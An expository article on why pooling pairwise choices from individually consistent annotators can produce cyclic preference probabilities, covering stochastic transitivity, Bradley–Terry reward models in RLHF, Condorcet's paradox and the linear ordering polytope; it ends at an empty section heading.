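# How pooling consistent annotators can produce cyclic preference probabilities

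## Pairwise choices, pooled probabilities and what transitivity means for them

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator, who may be a person or a model, looks at two items, A and B, and chooses the better one. Psychologists and researchers who study tournaments have worked with such judgments since the 1920s. Developers of language models now collect them in large numbers because the task is simple and the answers fit directly into standard models of choice. Most collections draw on many annotators, and whoever uses the data usually pools their choices into one number for each pair, the share of choices that went to A. Pooling can produce a cycle, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, even when every annotator has a consistent ranking of all three.

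### Rankings and pools

A strict ranking orders all the items from best to worst, without ties. An annotator who holds one always chooses the higher-ranked item in a pair. These choices are transitive, meaning that if A is chosen over B and B over C, then A is chosen over C. Three items form three pairs, so there are eight possible combinations of choices. Six of these correspond to the six possible rankings, and the other two are cycles that no ranking can produce. Five items form ten pairs and allow 1,024 combinations, of which only 120 come from a ranking.

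Now take a pool of annotators of several types. Each type k has a share w(k) of the pool, the shares add up to 1, and an annotator of type k chooses A over B with probability p(k; A,B). Such a collection of types with their shares is a mixture. The pooled probability is the average over the types, weighted by share:

p(A,B) = w(1) · p(1; A,B) + w(2) · p(2; A,B) + … + w(n) · p(n; A,B)

This is the chance that an annotator drawn at random from the pool chooses A over B. Annotators have to pick one of the two, so p(B,A) = 1 − p(A,B). For annotators with strict rankings, every p(k; A,B) is 1 or 0, and the sum is the share of the pool that ranks A above B. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity for a language model's responses, where it is the fraction of annotators who prefer one response to the other, given the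 prompt.

Suppose 60% of a pool of annotators rank the items A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. Then p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) all equal 0.6, although each annotator's own probability for every pair is 0 or 1.

Annotators may also be unsure. In the model of *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), each comparison goes to a randomly drawn annotator who has their own score for each item. The annotator tends to choose the higher-scored item, but picks the lower-scored one more often when the scores are close. The formula for the pooled probability stays the same, but each annotator's term now lies between 0 and 1 instead of being exactly 0 or 1.

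Averaging discards information. If half of a pool rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, all three pooled probabilities are 1/2. They are also 1/2 if half rank B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if every annotator tosses a coin. Halpern and colleagues point out that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same pooled probabilities, so nobody can recover the pool's true composition once the annotators' identities are gone.

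### Three strengths of transitivity

For a single ranking, transitivity either holds or fails. For probabilities, it has several versions, which differ in how large p(A,C) must be when p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2. Each version must hold for any three items in any order.

- Weak stochastic transitivity (WST): p(A,C) ≥ 1/2
- Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST): p(A,C) ≥ min{p(A,B), p(B,C)}
- Strong stochastic transitivity (SST): p(A,C) ≥ max{p(A,B), p(B,C)}

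With p(A,B) fixed at 0.6 and p(B,C) at 0.7, lowering p(A,C) breaks the conditions one after another.

| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | WST | MST | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.80 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 | holds | holds | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | fails | fails | fails |

SST implies MST, and MST implies WST. SST is based on the idea that items lie on a single scale. If A lies above B and B above C, then the distance from A to C is at least as great as either of the shorter distances. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on random choice, derives the SST bound from this picture. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under SST the error in estimating all the probabilities can shrink roughly in proportion to one over the number of items, whereas MST and WST are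 too loose to permit meaningful estimation.

WST is the condition that matters most for cycles. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) counts it among the least restrictive notions of stochastic transitivity. WST holds exactly when the majority relation, in which A stands at least level with B whenever p(A,B) ≥ 1/2, is transitive. The last row of the table violates WST because a 60% majority favours A over B, a 70% majority favours B over C, and a 55% majority favours C over A, which forms a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle.

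Every majority cycle violates WST, but when there are ties, WST can also fail without a cycle. If p(A,C) were exactly 0.5 in the table, there would be no strict loop, yet WST would still fail, because C would be level with A and A ahead of B while C loses to B. WST also does not account for margins. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) object in *Transitivity of Preferences* that it treats a choice probability of 0.500001 the same as certainty.

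### One score per item

The most common model of pairwise choice gives each item a single number. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 for tournaments, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, hence the name Bradley–Terry model. With s(A) for the score of item A, the model is

p(A,B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 1/2, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the differences stay the same.

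A model of this form always satisfies SST, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If p(A,B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B,C) ≥ 1/2, then s(A) ≥ s(B) ≥ s(C), so the gap s(A) − s(C) is at least as large as each of the gaps s(A) − s(B) and s(B) − s(C).
2. Since σ increases with the gap, p(A,C) ≥ max{p(A,B), p(B,C)}.

The proof works for any increasing function of the difference in scores, not only the logistic curve. Thurstone's 1927 model, for example, uses the normal curve. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) calls this family of models linear stochastic transitivity. No model in the family can produce a majority cycle, whatever the scores.

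The Bradley–Terry model is more restrictive than SST. It sets the log odds of a choice, log[p(A,B) / (1 − p(A,B))], equal to the difference between the two options' scores, and these differences cancel around any loop. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the resulting test: exact Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. The pool described above has only two blocs of consistent annotators, with 60% ranking A, B, C and 40% the reverse. It contains no cycle and meets SST, but it fails this test. Its log odds are about 0.41 for each of the three pairs, so the sum from A to B to C and back to A is 0.41 + 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.41. Scores that reproduce p(A,B) and p(B,C) would put p(A,C) at 0.69, while the pool has 0.6.

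The Bradley–Terry model has too few free scores to represent every possible set of pairwise probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, whereas the model has only n − 1 free scores. Ten items therefore have 45 probabilities but only 9 free scores. Having so few scores is also the model's attraction, since it allows predictions for pairs that no one has compared.

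### From choices to a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use pairwise choices to adjust a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. For each prompt, models produce two responses and an annotator picks one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the usual training record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. The record has no field for the annotator. The same text warns against treating these records as ground truth, because the judgments depend on instructions, culture and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

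Annotators often disagree in the datasets where this has been measured. MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons, each with four labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that its annotators disagreed about the better response in roughly 39% of the pairs, after excluding those in which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. Developers tend to discard most of this information before training. *ResponseRank* (2025), which also uses MultiPref, keeps one of the four labels at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the other common practice, which is to assume that annotators share the same preferences and merge their labels by majority vote or rank aggregation.

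Some developers collect more labels and then filter them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA obtained three to five independent judgments on each comparison, on a scale from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". They kept the three judgments that agreed most, dropped the comparison if even these lay far apart, and averaged the rest. They regard large disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that annotators had overlooked something. This filtering is sensible for a developer who wants clean labels, but it removes some of the disagreement needed to estimate the pooled probability.

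Annotator identities are often missing too. According to *MixDPO* (2026), about 115 annotators labelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, but the release does not show who labelled what. Newer datasets take more account of differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the Community Alignment dataset had 3,603 annotators in five countries, who were told to follow their own opinion instead of an external rubric.

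A few labels per pair are not enough to estimate a pooled probability well. If a pool is evenly split on a pair, four randomly drawn annotators will all choose the same response one time in eight. By comparison, Toyoda's simulations of a test for WST use between 100 and 900 comparisons of every pair. A cycle also requires at least three responses to the same prompt, so a dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain one.

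From such records developers fit a reward model, which gives each response one score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the standard construction. One takes a language model and adds a small output layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number r. The Bradley–Terry formula then supplies the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another, with r in the place of the score. Training minimises the average of

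loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If both responses have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. Over many thousands of comparisons, minimizing this loss raises the scores of chosen responses relative to those of rejected ones. Developers then train the language model further to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

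If 60% of the labels for a pair favor the first response, and that pair is fitted alone, the average loss is lowest when the score difference is about 0.41, where σ equals 0.6. The result is the same whether 60 annotators firmly prefer the first response and 40 the second, or 100 annotators all waver and each choose the first with probability 0.6. Fitting scores this way treats disagreement between people as if it were noise around a common opinion. For a single pair, the fitted probability still matches the share of labels. With three or more responses, each response has one score that is used in every pair that includes it, and no set of scores can fit all the pairs if the pooled preferences are cyclic.

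### Two meanings of "inconsistent"

Calling the labels in a divided pool inconsistent is ambiguous. Regenwetter and colleagues, psychologists who study individual decisions, separate two meanings of the word. Variability means that people want different things, or that one person wants different things on different occasions, like an annotator who favours short answers in the morning and thorough ones in the evening. Structural inconsistency means that a preference breaks the rules of rational choice at a single moment. For example, an annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time has a cyclic preference, which no ranking can describe.

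Researchers have often confused the two, partly because of WST. Tversky, whose 1969 experiments started much of the literature on intransitive choice, defined a person as preferring x to y when they chose x in most of the trials, and he tested whether preferences in this sense were transitive. Regenwetter and colleagues trace WST to the assumption that each person has one fixed preference and departs from it only through random error. Under that assumption, a violation of WST is evidence against transitive preferences. But the assumption becomes less plausible when someone chooses each option about half the time, because nearly half of their choices would then have to be errors.

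Their alternative is the mixture model, in which every choice comes from some strict ranking, but the ranking may change from one occasion to the next. The formula is the one given above for a pool of annotators, except that it averages over one person's rankings at different moments instead of different people's rankings. The model does not imply WST, so the averaged probabilities can violate WST even if no person held a cyclic preference at any moment. Determining whether anyone did would require further evidence, which training records without annotator names don't contain.

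An average over people need not behave like any one of them. For majorities, a pool of three rankings is enough to show it.

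## How three consistent rankings make a cycle

Suppose a pool of annotators ranks three items from best to worst. One third rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Each annotator has a strict ranking and follows it without error.

| Group | Share | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1/3 | A | B | A |
| BCA | 1/3 | B | B | C |
| CAB | 1/3 | A | C | C |
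| Whole pool | 1 | A, by 2/3 | B, by 2/3 | C, by 2/3 |

The pooled probabilities p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) all equal 2/3, so the majority preferences form a cycle. A different two thirds of the pool makes up each majority. The ABC and CAB groups put A above B, the ABC and BCA groups put B above C, and the BCA and CAB groups put C above A. Each group is in the majority on two of the three comparisons.

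A consistent annotator who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. In this pool, only the ABC group holds both of those preferences, and it does choose A over C. The other two groups each hold only one of them, so they can consistently rank C above A, and both do. If two thirds of a pool prefer A to B and two thirds prefer B to C, at least a third hold both preferences and must prefer A to C. Consistent annotators therefore cannot produce a cycle in which all three probabilities exceed 2/3.

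Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is tied, every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. For example, majorities might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Otherwise, a majority prefers A to C, and A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces a cycle of any length to three items.

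### From church elections to Condorcet's paradox

The example is the simplest case of Condorcet's paradox, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who published it in 1785. About five hundred years earlier, Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher and theologian, had proposed electing abbots and bishops by pairwise comparison. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2001), in *Llull's Writings on Electoral Systems*, published the first edition of what they take to be his earliest tract on the subject, written before 1283. In this system, electors vote on every pair of candidates, which takes 120 votes for 16 candidates. They mark a dot for the winner of each vote and elect the candidate with the most dots. Colomer (2013), in *Ramon Llull*, considers this kind of system more effective at producing a winner than Condorcet's. If the three leading candidates formed a cycle, Llull's electors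 would see only a tie in dots, for which he prescribed another vote and then drawing lots.

It is doubtful that Llull knew about cycles. McLean and London (1992), in *Ramon Lull and the Theory of Voting*, thought he would deserve credit for discovering them if he had meant the winner to be the candidate with the most victories, but they read his novel *Blanquerna* as describing a method that adds up votes instead. The method in the Llull tract that Hägele and Pukelsheim published in 2001 does count victories, but the tract contains no example of a cycle, and the three-elector illustration in their commentary is modern. They argue that Llull expected honest electors to find a single truth set by God, which would have given him little reason to look for contradictory majorities.

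By 1299 Llull had moved to a shorter procedure, in which the loser of each vote drops out and the winner meets the next candidate. With nine candidates, it takes 8 votes instead of 36. McLean and London point out that this procedure cannot detect a cycle, because it skips many pairs. With the three groups above, it elects whichever candidate enters last. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A.

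Condorcet recognised the problem, though he used a more complicated example than the three-voter one. He called cyclic results "contradictory systems". In a later part of *The French Connection*, on the Mathematical Association of America's website, Barnett quotes Condorcet's view that such results cannot arise without uncertainty in the voters' opinions. He looked for a procedure that would pick the candidate most likely to be the correct choice. This approach treats votes as fallible judgments about one right answer, which fits the pool above badly because every annotator in it is certain. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) introduced the word "cycle" in 1876.

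Condorcet's vote shares become pooled preference probabilities when a dataset samples annotators with strict rankings. A two-thirds majority becomes a probability of 2/3, and cyclic majorities violate WST. Liu and colleagues give the example in this form, for a population ranking three responses from a language model. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, describe the same paradox among people who judge AI agents.

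If a separate, randomly drawn annotator labels each of the three pairs, the labels form the loop from A to B to C and back to A with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the reverse loop with probability (1/3)³ = 1/27. On average, a third of these three-label sets are cyclic. If one annotator labels all three pairs, the set is never cyclic. Someone who has the labels but not the annotators' names cannot tell whether one annotator or several labeled a set, and might mistake the cyclic sets for careless work.

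### One person as a pool

The three rankings can also belong to one person on different days. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with a student, Jim, who sees his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two meeting places each time. After offering each pair 30 times, Jim begins to doubt her rationality, because she has chosen the alumni center (A) over the business library (B) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (C) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni center 20 times.

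She explains that she picks the place nearest to where she teaches. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni center, on Wednesdays next to the library and on Fridays across the street from the coffee shop. Her rankings by distance on those days are ABC, BCA and CAB. She is always consistent and uses the same criterion every time.

These rankings are possible only if the classrooms are a little way from the meeting places. If they were exactly at the meeting places, the distance from A to B would have to be shorter than from A to C, which would have to be shorter than from B to C, which would have to be shorter than from A to B, and that is impossible. If the three places are equally far apart and each classroom is a few steps from its own place towards the next, the rankings come out as described.

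Jim thinks of switching to Bob's adviser, who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices satisfy WST and look more orderly, but Regenwetter and colleagues show that nobody who chose by distance could have made them. With those two 90% rates, such a person would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. So even a pattern without a cycle can be impossible for a consistent ranker to produce.

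An annotator might be in the adviser's position if she judged responses by accuracy in one session, brevity in another and tone in a third. Her position would be different if she considered all three criteria at once and chose the response that was ahead on two of them. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, model this second kind of choice. Each item has several attributes, and the item that is ahead on most of them wins, subject to noise. Suppose the three criteria rank the items ABC, BCA and CAB, and there is no noise. An annotator who switches between criteria chooses A over B two thirds of the time, while one who takes a majority vote among them always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. The second annotator's preference is cyclic at a single moment, a structural inconsistency that the adviser never shows.

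### The exact condition on six rankings

Real pools are unlikely to split into three equal groups, and three items have six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues give the exact condition for a cycle when annotators hold any of the six. Let the name of a ranking stand for its share of the pool. Then

p(A,B) = ABC + CAB + ACB

p(B,C) = ABC + BCA + BAC

p(C,A) = BCA + CAB + CBA

The pooled preference is cyclic if and only if all three sums are above 1/2 or all three are below it. If they are all below, the cycle runs the other way, from A to C to B and back to A.

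A little algebra makes the condition easier to apply. An annotator with the ranking ABC and one with CBA disagree about every pair, so removing both of them changes no majority. The same goes for BCA and ACB, and for CAB and BAC. Only the surplus of each ranking over its opposite matters:

u = ABC − CBA

v = BCA − ACB

w = CAB − BAC

p(A,B) is above 1/2 exactly when u + w > v, p(B,C) when u + v > w, and p(C,A) when v + w > u. All three are above 1/2, forming a cycle, when each surplus is positive and less than the sum of the other two. For a cycle in the other direction, the surpluses of CBA, ACB and BAC must meet the same condition.

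| | ABC | BCA | CAB | CBA | ACB | BAC | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | 25% | 22% | 20% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Second pool | 40% | 15% | 12% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

In the first pool, the surpluses are 13, 11 and 10 percentage points, and the majorities form a cycle even though a third of the annotators hold rankings that work against it. In the second pool, the surpluses are 28, 4 and 2 points. The ABC surplus is larger than the other two combined, so the majorities rank the items A, B, C.

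So a cycle can form without the perfect symmetry of the textbook example, but ABC, BCA and CAB (or their three opposites) must all be present, because each must outnumber its opposite. A cycle among annotators with exact rankings therefore needs at least three types of annotator.

### Annotators who waver

Real annotators also make errors. Suppose the three groups are still equal in size, but each annotator now gives their first, second and third items scores of 2s, s and 0, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The number s sets how decisive they are. For the pair A and B, the ABC group has a score difference of s in favour of A, and so does the CAB group. The BCA group has a difference of 2s in favour of B. The pooled probability is

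p(A,B) = (2σ(s) + σ(−2s)) / 3

By symmetry, p(B,C) and p(C,A) have the same value. The table gives it for four values of s, along with the number of labels a pair would need for the lead over 1/2 to reach two standard errors, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured from annotators.

| s | Chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring items | p(A,B) = p(B,C) = p(C,A) | Labels needed per pair, roughly |
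|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.505 | 47,000 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.527 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.593 | 120 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.655 | 40 |

Each group satisfies SST, as every Bradley–Terry model does, yet the pool violates even WST. It does so for every positive s. To see why, write h(z) = σ(z) − 1/2 for the amount by which a score difference of z lifts a choice probability above 1/2. Then

p(A,B) − 1/2 = (2h(s) − h(2s)) / 3

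Above zero, the logistic curve flattens as it rises, so h(2s) is less than 2h(s) and the right-hand side is positive. Noise therefore shrinks the cycle without removing it. The table also shows that the cycle quickly becomes hard to detect. If annotators choose the better of two neighbouring items only 62% of the time, nobody would notice the cycle in a dataset of ordinary size.

### Why averaging probabilities breaks transitivity

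The score differences in this example average to zero for each pair. For A against B, two groups contribute +s each and one contributes −2s. Averaging the annotators' scores before calculating probabilities would give all three items the same mean, s, so no item would be preferred. Averaged scores can never produce a cycle, because each item gets a single number and the ordering of numbers is transitive.

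Pooling instead averages the probabilities, after the curve has been applied to each annotator's score difference. The curve compresses large differences more than small ones. At s = 2, the two groups that mildly prefer A each choose it with probability 0.88, which is 0.38 above even. The group that strongly prefers B chooses A with probability 0.02, which is 0.48 below even. Its score difference is twice as large, but its probability is only about a quarter further from even, so the average still favors A. The same happens with the other two pairs, with a different group holding the strong opposing preference each time.

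If probabilities rose in a straight line with score differences, averaging the probabilities would be equivalent to averaging the differences, and no pool could be cyclic. The logistic curve is nearly straight over small differences, so the cycle almost vanishes at s = 0.5. But no curve can keep rising in a straight line, because probabilities cannot exceed 1. Thurstone's normal curve also flattens above zero, so it produces a cycle too, with a pooled probability of about 0.568 at s = 1 for the same three groups.

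Noise alone doesn't normally produce a cycle. A single Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model is noisy and still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity (WST). Makhijani and Ugander's proof for such models relies on every item's value varying with independent noise from the same distribution.

The proof fails if the noise differs from item to item. Makhijani and Ugander give the example of Efron's dice, where each die stands for an item and the number rolled is the item's momentary value. Die A has four 4s and two 0s, B has only 3s, C has two 6s and four 2s, and D has three 5s and three 1s. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. No two dice share a number, so any throw of all four puts them in a strict order. A person whose impressions of the items varied in this way would, like the adviser, be a pool of consistent rankings.

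### Two types can be enough

With exact rankings, two types of annotators cannot form a cycle. If one type is larger, the majority follows its ranking on every pair. If the two are equal, a majority exists only where both agree, and the preferences they share are transitive. Ties can still violate WST. If the original pool loses its ABC group, half the remaining annotators rank B, C, A and half rank C, A, B. Then p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 1/2, so WST requires p(A,C) to be at least 1/2. But everyone prefers C to A, so p(A,C) is 0.

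With noisy annotators, two types are enough for a strict cycle. Suppose 60% of a pool mildly prefer C to B and B to A, with scores of 2 for C, 1 for B and 0 for A. The other 40% firmly hold the opposite ranking, with scores of 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for C. The mixture formula gives

p(A,B) = p(B,C) = 0.6 · σ(−1) + 0.4 · σ(5) ≈ 0.559

p(C,A) = 0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−10) ≈ 0.528

The pool prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, again because the curve flattens. Between neighbouring items, the minority chooses its favourite 99.3% of the time and the majority only 73%, so the pool's preference matches the minority's. Between A and C, the minority's probability can barely rise further, but the majority's rises to 88%, which is enough for the larger group to determine the pool's preference. The mean scores of A, B and C are 4, 2.6 and 1.2, so the pool's preference for C over A goes against their ranking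 by mean score.

A pool like this might have a minority that always wants short answers and a majority that leans towards longer ones. The cycle depends on how decisive each group is. If the majority were as decisive as the minority, its preference would win in every pair.

The unequal shares matter too, because two Bradley–Terry types with equal shares cannot form a strict cycle, whatever their scores. Let d(1) and d(2) be the score differences between A and B for the first and second types.

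1. The pooled probability p(A,B) is the average of σ(d(1)) and σ(d(2)), so it is above 1/2 exactly when σ(d(1)) > 1 − σ(d(2)).
2. The logistic curve is symmetric, so 1 − σ(d(2)) = σ(−d(2)). Since the curve is increasing, the condition becomes d(1) > −d(2), or d(1) + d(2) > 0.
3. This says that the sum of the two types' scores is higher for A than for B. The pool therefore prefers whichever item has the higher summed score, and a ranking by sums has no cycles.

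Replacing "above" with "at least" throughout the proof shows that such a pool satisfies WST even when there are ties. The proof uses only the symmetry of the curve and the fact that it keeps rising, so it also applies to Thurstone's model. The proof fails for three equal types, as the earlier example shows.

Two types are guaranteed not to produce a strict cycle only if they split the pool evenly. With any other shares, a strict cycle is possible when the smaller type is nearly certain of its preferences. The larger type's preferences must be weak enough for the smaller type to outweigh them on neighbouring items, but strong enough to outweigh the smaller type's when the score gap doubles. Some score difference always meets both requirements. For example, if 90% of the pool give C, B and A scores of 0.3, 0.15 and 0, and 10% give them 0, 10 and 20, then p(A,B) and p(B,C) are about 0.516 and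 p(C,A) is about 0.517.

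## Which pooled patterns consistent rankers can and cannot produce

Annotators with strict rankings can together produce a cycle of two-thirds majorities, but no group of them could reproduce the choices of Bob's adviser, who chose A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time. The rule that separates these cases follows from what a single ranking can contribute to the pool.

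### The triangle inequality and the ceiling on cycles

Take the expression p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C). For one annotator with a strict ranking, each term is 0 or 1. The expression could reach 2 only if the annotator chose A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking allows. Every ranking therefore contributes at most 1, and so does any weighted average of rankings:

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1

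This triangle inequality must hold for any three items in any order, and it sets a minimum for p(A,C). When p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.9, the minimum is 0.8, so p(A,C) cannot be 0.7. When they are 0.6 and 0.7, the minimum is only 0.3, so p(A,C) can fall well below 1/2 and complete a cycle.

Because p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), the inequality is equivalent to p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2. This form extends to loops of k items, in which each item is compared with the next and the last with the first. No ranking can place every item above the next one in the loop, because the item it ranks highest is also above the item before it. The k pooled probabilities that each item beats the next therefore sum to at most k − 1. If they are all equal, none can exceed (k − 1)/k, which is 2/3 for three items and 3/4 for four. Pooling the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC in equal shares reaches the four-item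 limit.

When a longer cycle has stronger majorities on its links, some pairs outside the cycle have weaker majorities or tie. In the four-item pool, A ties with C and B ties with D. *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) shows that if every pair has a strict majority and there is a cycle, at least one majority is no larger than 2/3. This is because such a pattern always contains a cycle of three, and a ranking can agree with only one or two of its links.

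The ceiling is lower when the items' values vary independently, as they do with Efron's dice. It is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, for three items and 2/3 for four, which Efron's dice attain. As the number of items grows, it approaches 3/4, whereas the ceiling for rankings approaches 1. Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues (2013), in *Intransitive Dice*, trace cycles among independent values to a 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła. Vuksanovic and Hildebrand (2020), in *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities*, credit Steinhaus, Trybuła, Chang and Usiskin with the early work on how strong these cycles can be.

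Three items with independent values can form a cycle in which each preference has probability 0.618. Item A always has the value 3. Item B has the value 2 with probability 0.618 and 5 otherwise, and item C has the value 4 with probability 0.618 and 1 otherwise. A beats B when B is 2, and C beats A when C is 4, each with probability 0.618. B beats C when B is 5, or when B is 2 and C is 1, which has probability 0.382 + 0.618 · 0.382 = 0.618.

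A pool of rankings can produce a stronger cycle than independent item values can, because the values in a pool can be correlated. In the three-ranking pool, for example, everyone who ranks A first ranks B second. So if all three preference probabilities in a pooled cycle were 0.65, differences between annotators could explain it, but independent fluctuations in the items' values could not.

### The set of all averages

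The three probabilities p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) define a point in a cube. Six of the cube's eight corners represent the six rankings, and the other two represent the perfect cycles. A pool's point is the average of the ranking corners, weighted by the share of annotators who hold each ranking, and each such average is the point for some pool. Together these averages form the linear ordering polytope (a polytope is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions). For three items, it is the cube with its two cyclic corners cut off by the triangle inequalities.

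With more items, the shape has one dimension for each pair of items and one corner for each ranking. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) states that the triangle inequalities, together with the requirement that probabilities lie between 0 and 1, describe the shape completely if and only if there are at most five items. Five items have 20 triangle inequalities. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) gives the full number of constraints as 910 for six items and 87,472 for seven. For eight items, *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) reports only a lower bound of 488,602,996.

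A six-item example shows what the triangle inequalities miss. Call the items A, B, C, X, Y and Z, and suppose the whole pool prefers

- A to Y and Z
- B to X and Z
- C to X and Y

and splits evenly on every other pair. Every triangle inequality holds. But consider an annotator who ranks X above A. Since B and C are above X, and Y and Z are below A, this annotator must rank B above Y and C above Z. By the same reasoning, nobody can hold more than one of the three preferences X over A, Y over B and Z over C. Their shares can add up to 1 at most, while the even splits require 1.5. No pool of consistent rankers can produce this pattern.

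Listing all the constraints is hard, but a computer can easily check one pattern of moderate size without the full list. For six items, it searches for shares of the 720 possible rankings that reproduce the pattern. Psychologists also test people's choices against the polytope, though Michael Birnbaum has objected to their methods.

The polytope also covers annotators without fixed rankings. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* cites a 1960 result by Block and Marschak about choices made by comparing the items' values at the moment of choice. These values may vary and be correlated, but if they never tie, some mixture of strict rankings produces the same choice probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model qualifies, since Makhijani and Ugander describe it as a fixed score for each item plus random noise. A pool of Bradley–Terry annotators therefore satisfies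 the triangle inequalities and the 2/3 ceiling, however much the annotators differ.

Simple lapses also leave a pool inside the polytope. If annotators give the wrong answer with the same probability e on every pair, where e is at most 1/2, each pooled probability p becomes (1 − 2e) · p + e. This moves the pool's point straight towards the centre of the cube. Errors concentrated on one pair can move it outside the polytope. If everyone ranks A, B, C and answers perfectly on A against B and B against C, but gets A against C wrong 30% of the time, the triangle sum is 1.3. A violation can therefore come from one confusing comparison rather than cyclic preferences.

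### Mixtures and stochastic transitivity

Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and membership of the polytope are separate conditions, and neither implies the other.

| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | WST | MST | Mixture of rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | holds | fails | no |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | holds | fails | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | holds | holds | yes |

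The first row is the three-ranking pool and the second is Bob's adviser. WST ignores margins, so it does not rule out 0.7, which is too low next to two values of 0.9. The triangle inequality limits the sum of the probabilities, so it permits a cycle as long as the majorities are modest.

For three items, WST allows 3/4 of the cube's volume and the polytope 2/3. For five items, according to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, the polytope fills only 5% of the space of possible probabilities, and 2.88% of the space satisfies both conditions. Counting rankings gives 120/1,024, or about 12%, for WST alone. Requiring the probabilities to come from a mixture of rankings is thus restrictive, even though it allows cycles. These volumes treat every combination of probabilities as equally likely, so they don't measure how often real pools satisfy either condition.

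Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) implies the triangle inequalities. Suppose MST holds but p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) is greater than 2.

1. At least two of the three probabilities must exceed 1/2, because otherwise the sum would be at most 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2. Label the items so that these two are p(A,B) and p(B,C).
2. By MST, p(A,C) is at least the smaller of the two, so p(C,A) is at most 1 minus the smaller.
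3. Adding all three, the smaller cancels out and leaves at most 1 plus the larger. That cannot exceed 2, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for the loop in the other direction, so any three-item pattern that satisfies MST is a mixture of rankings. The same is true for four or five items if every triple satisfies MST, because the triangle inequalities are still sufficient. Some mixtures of rankings violate MST, as the third row of the table shows.

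### Any pattern of majorities is possible

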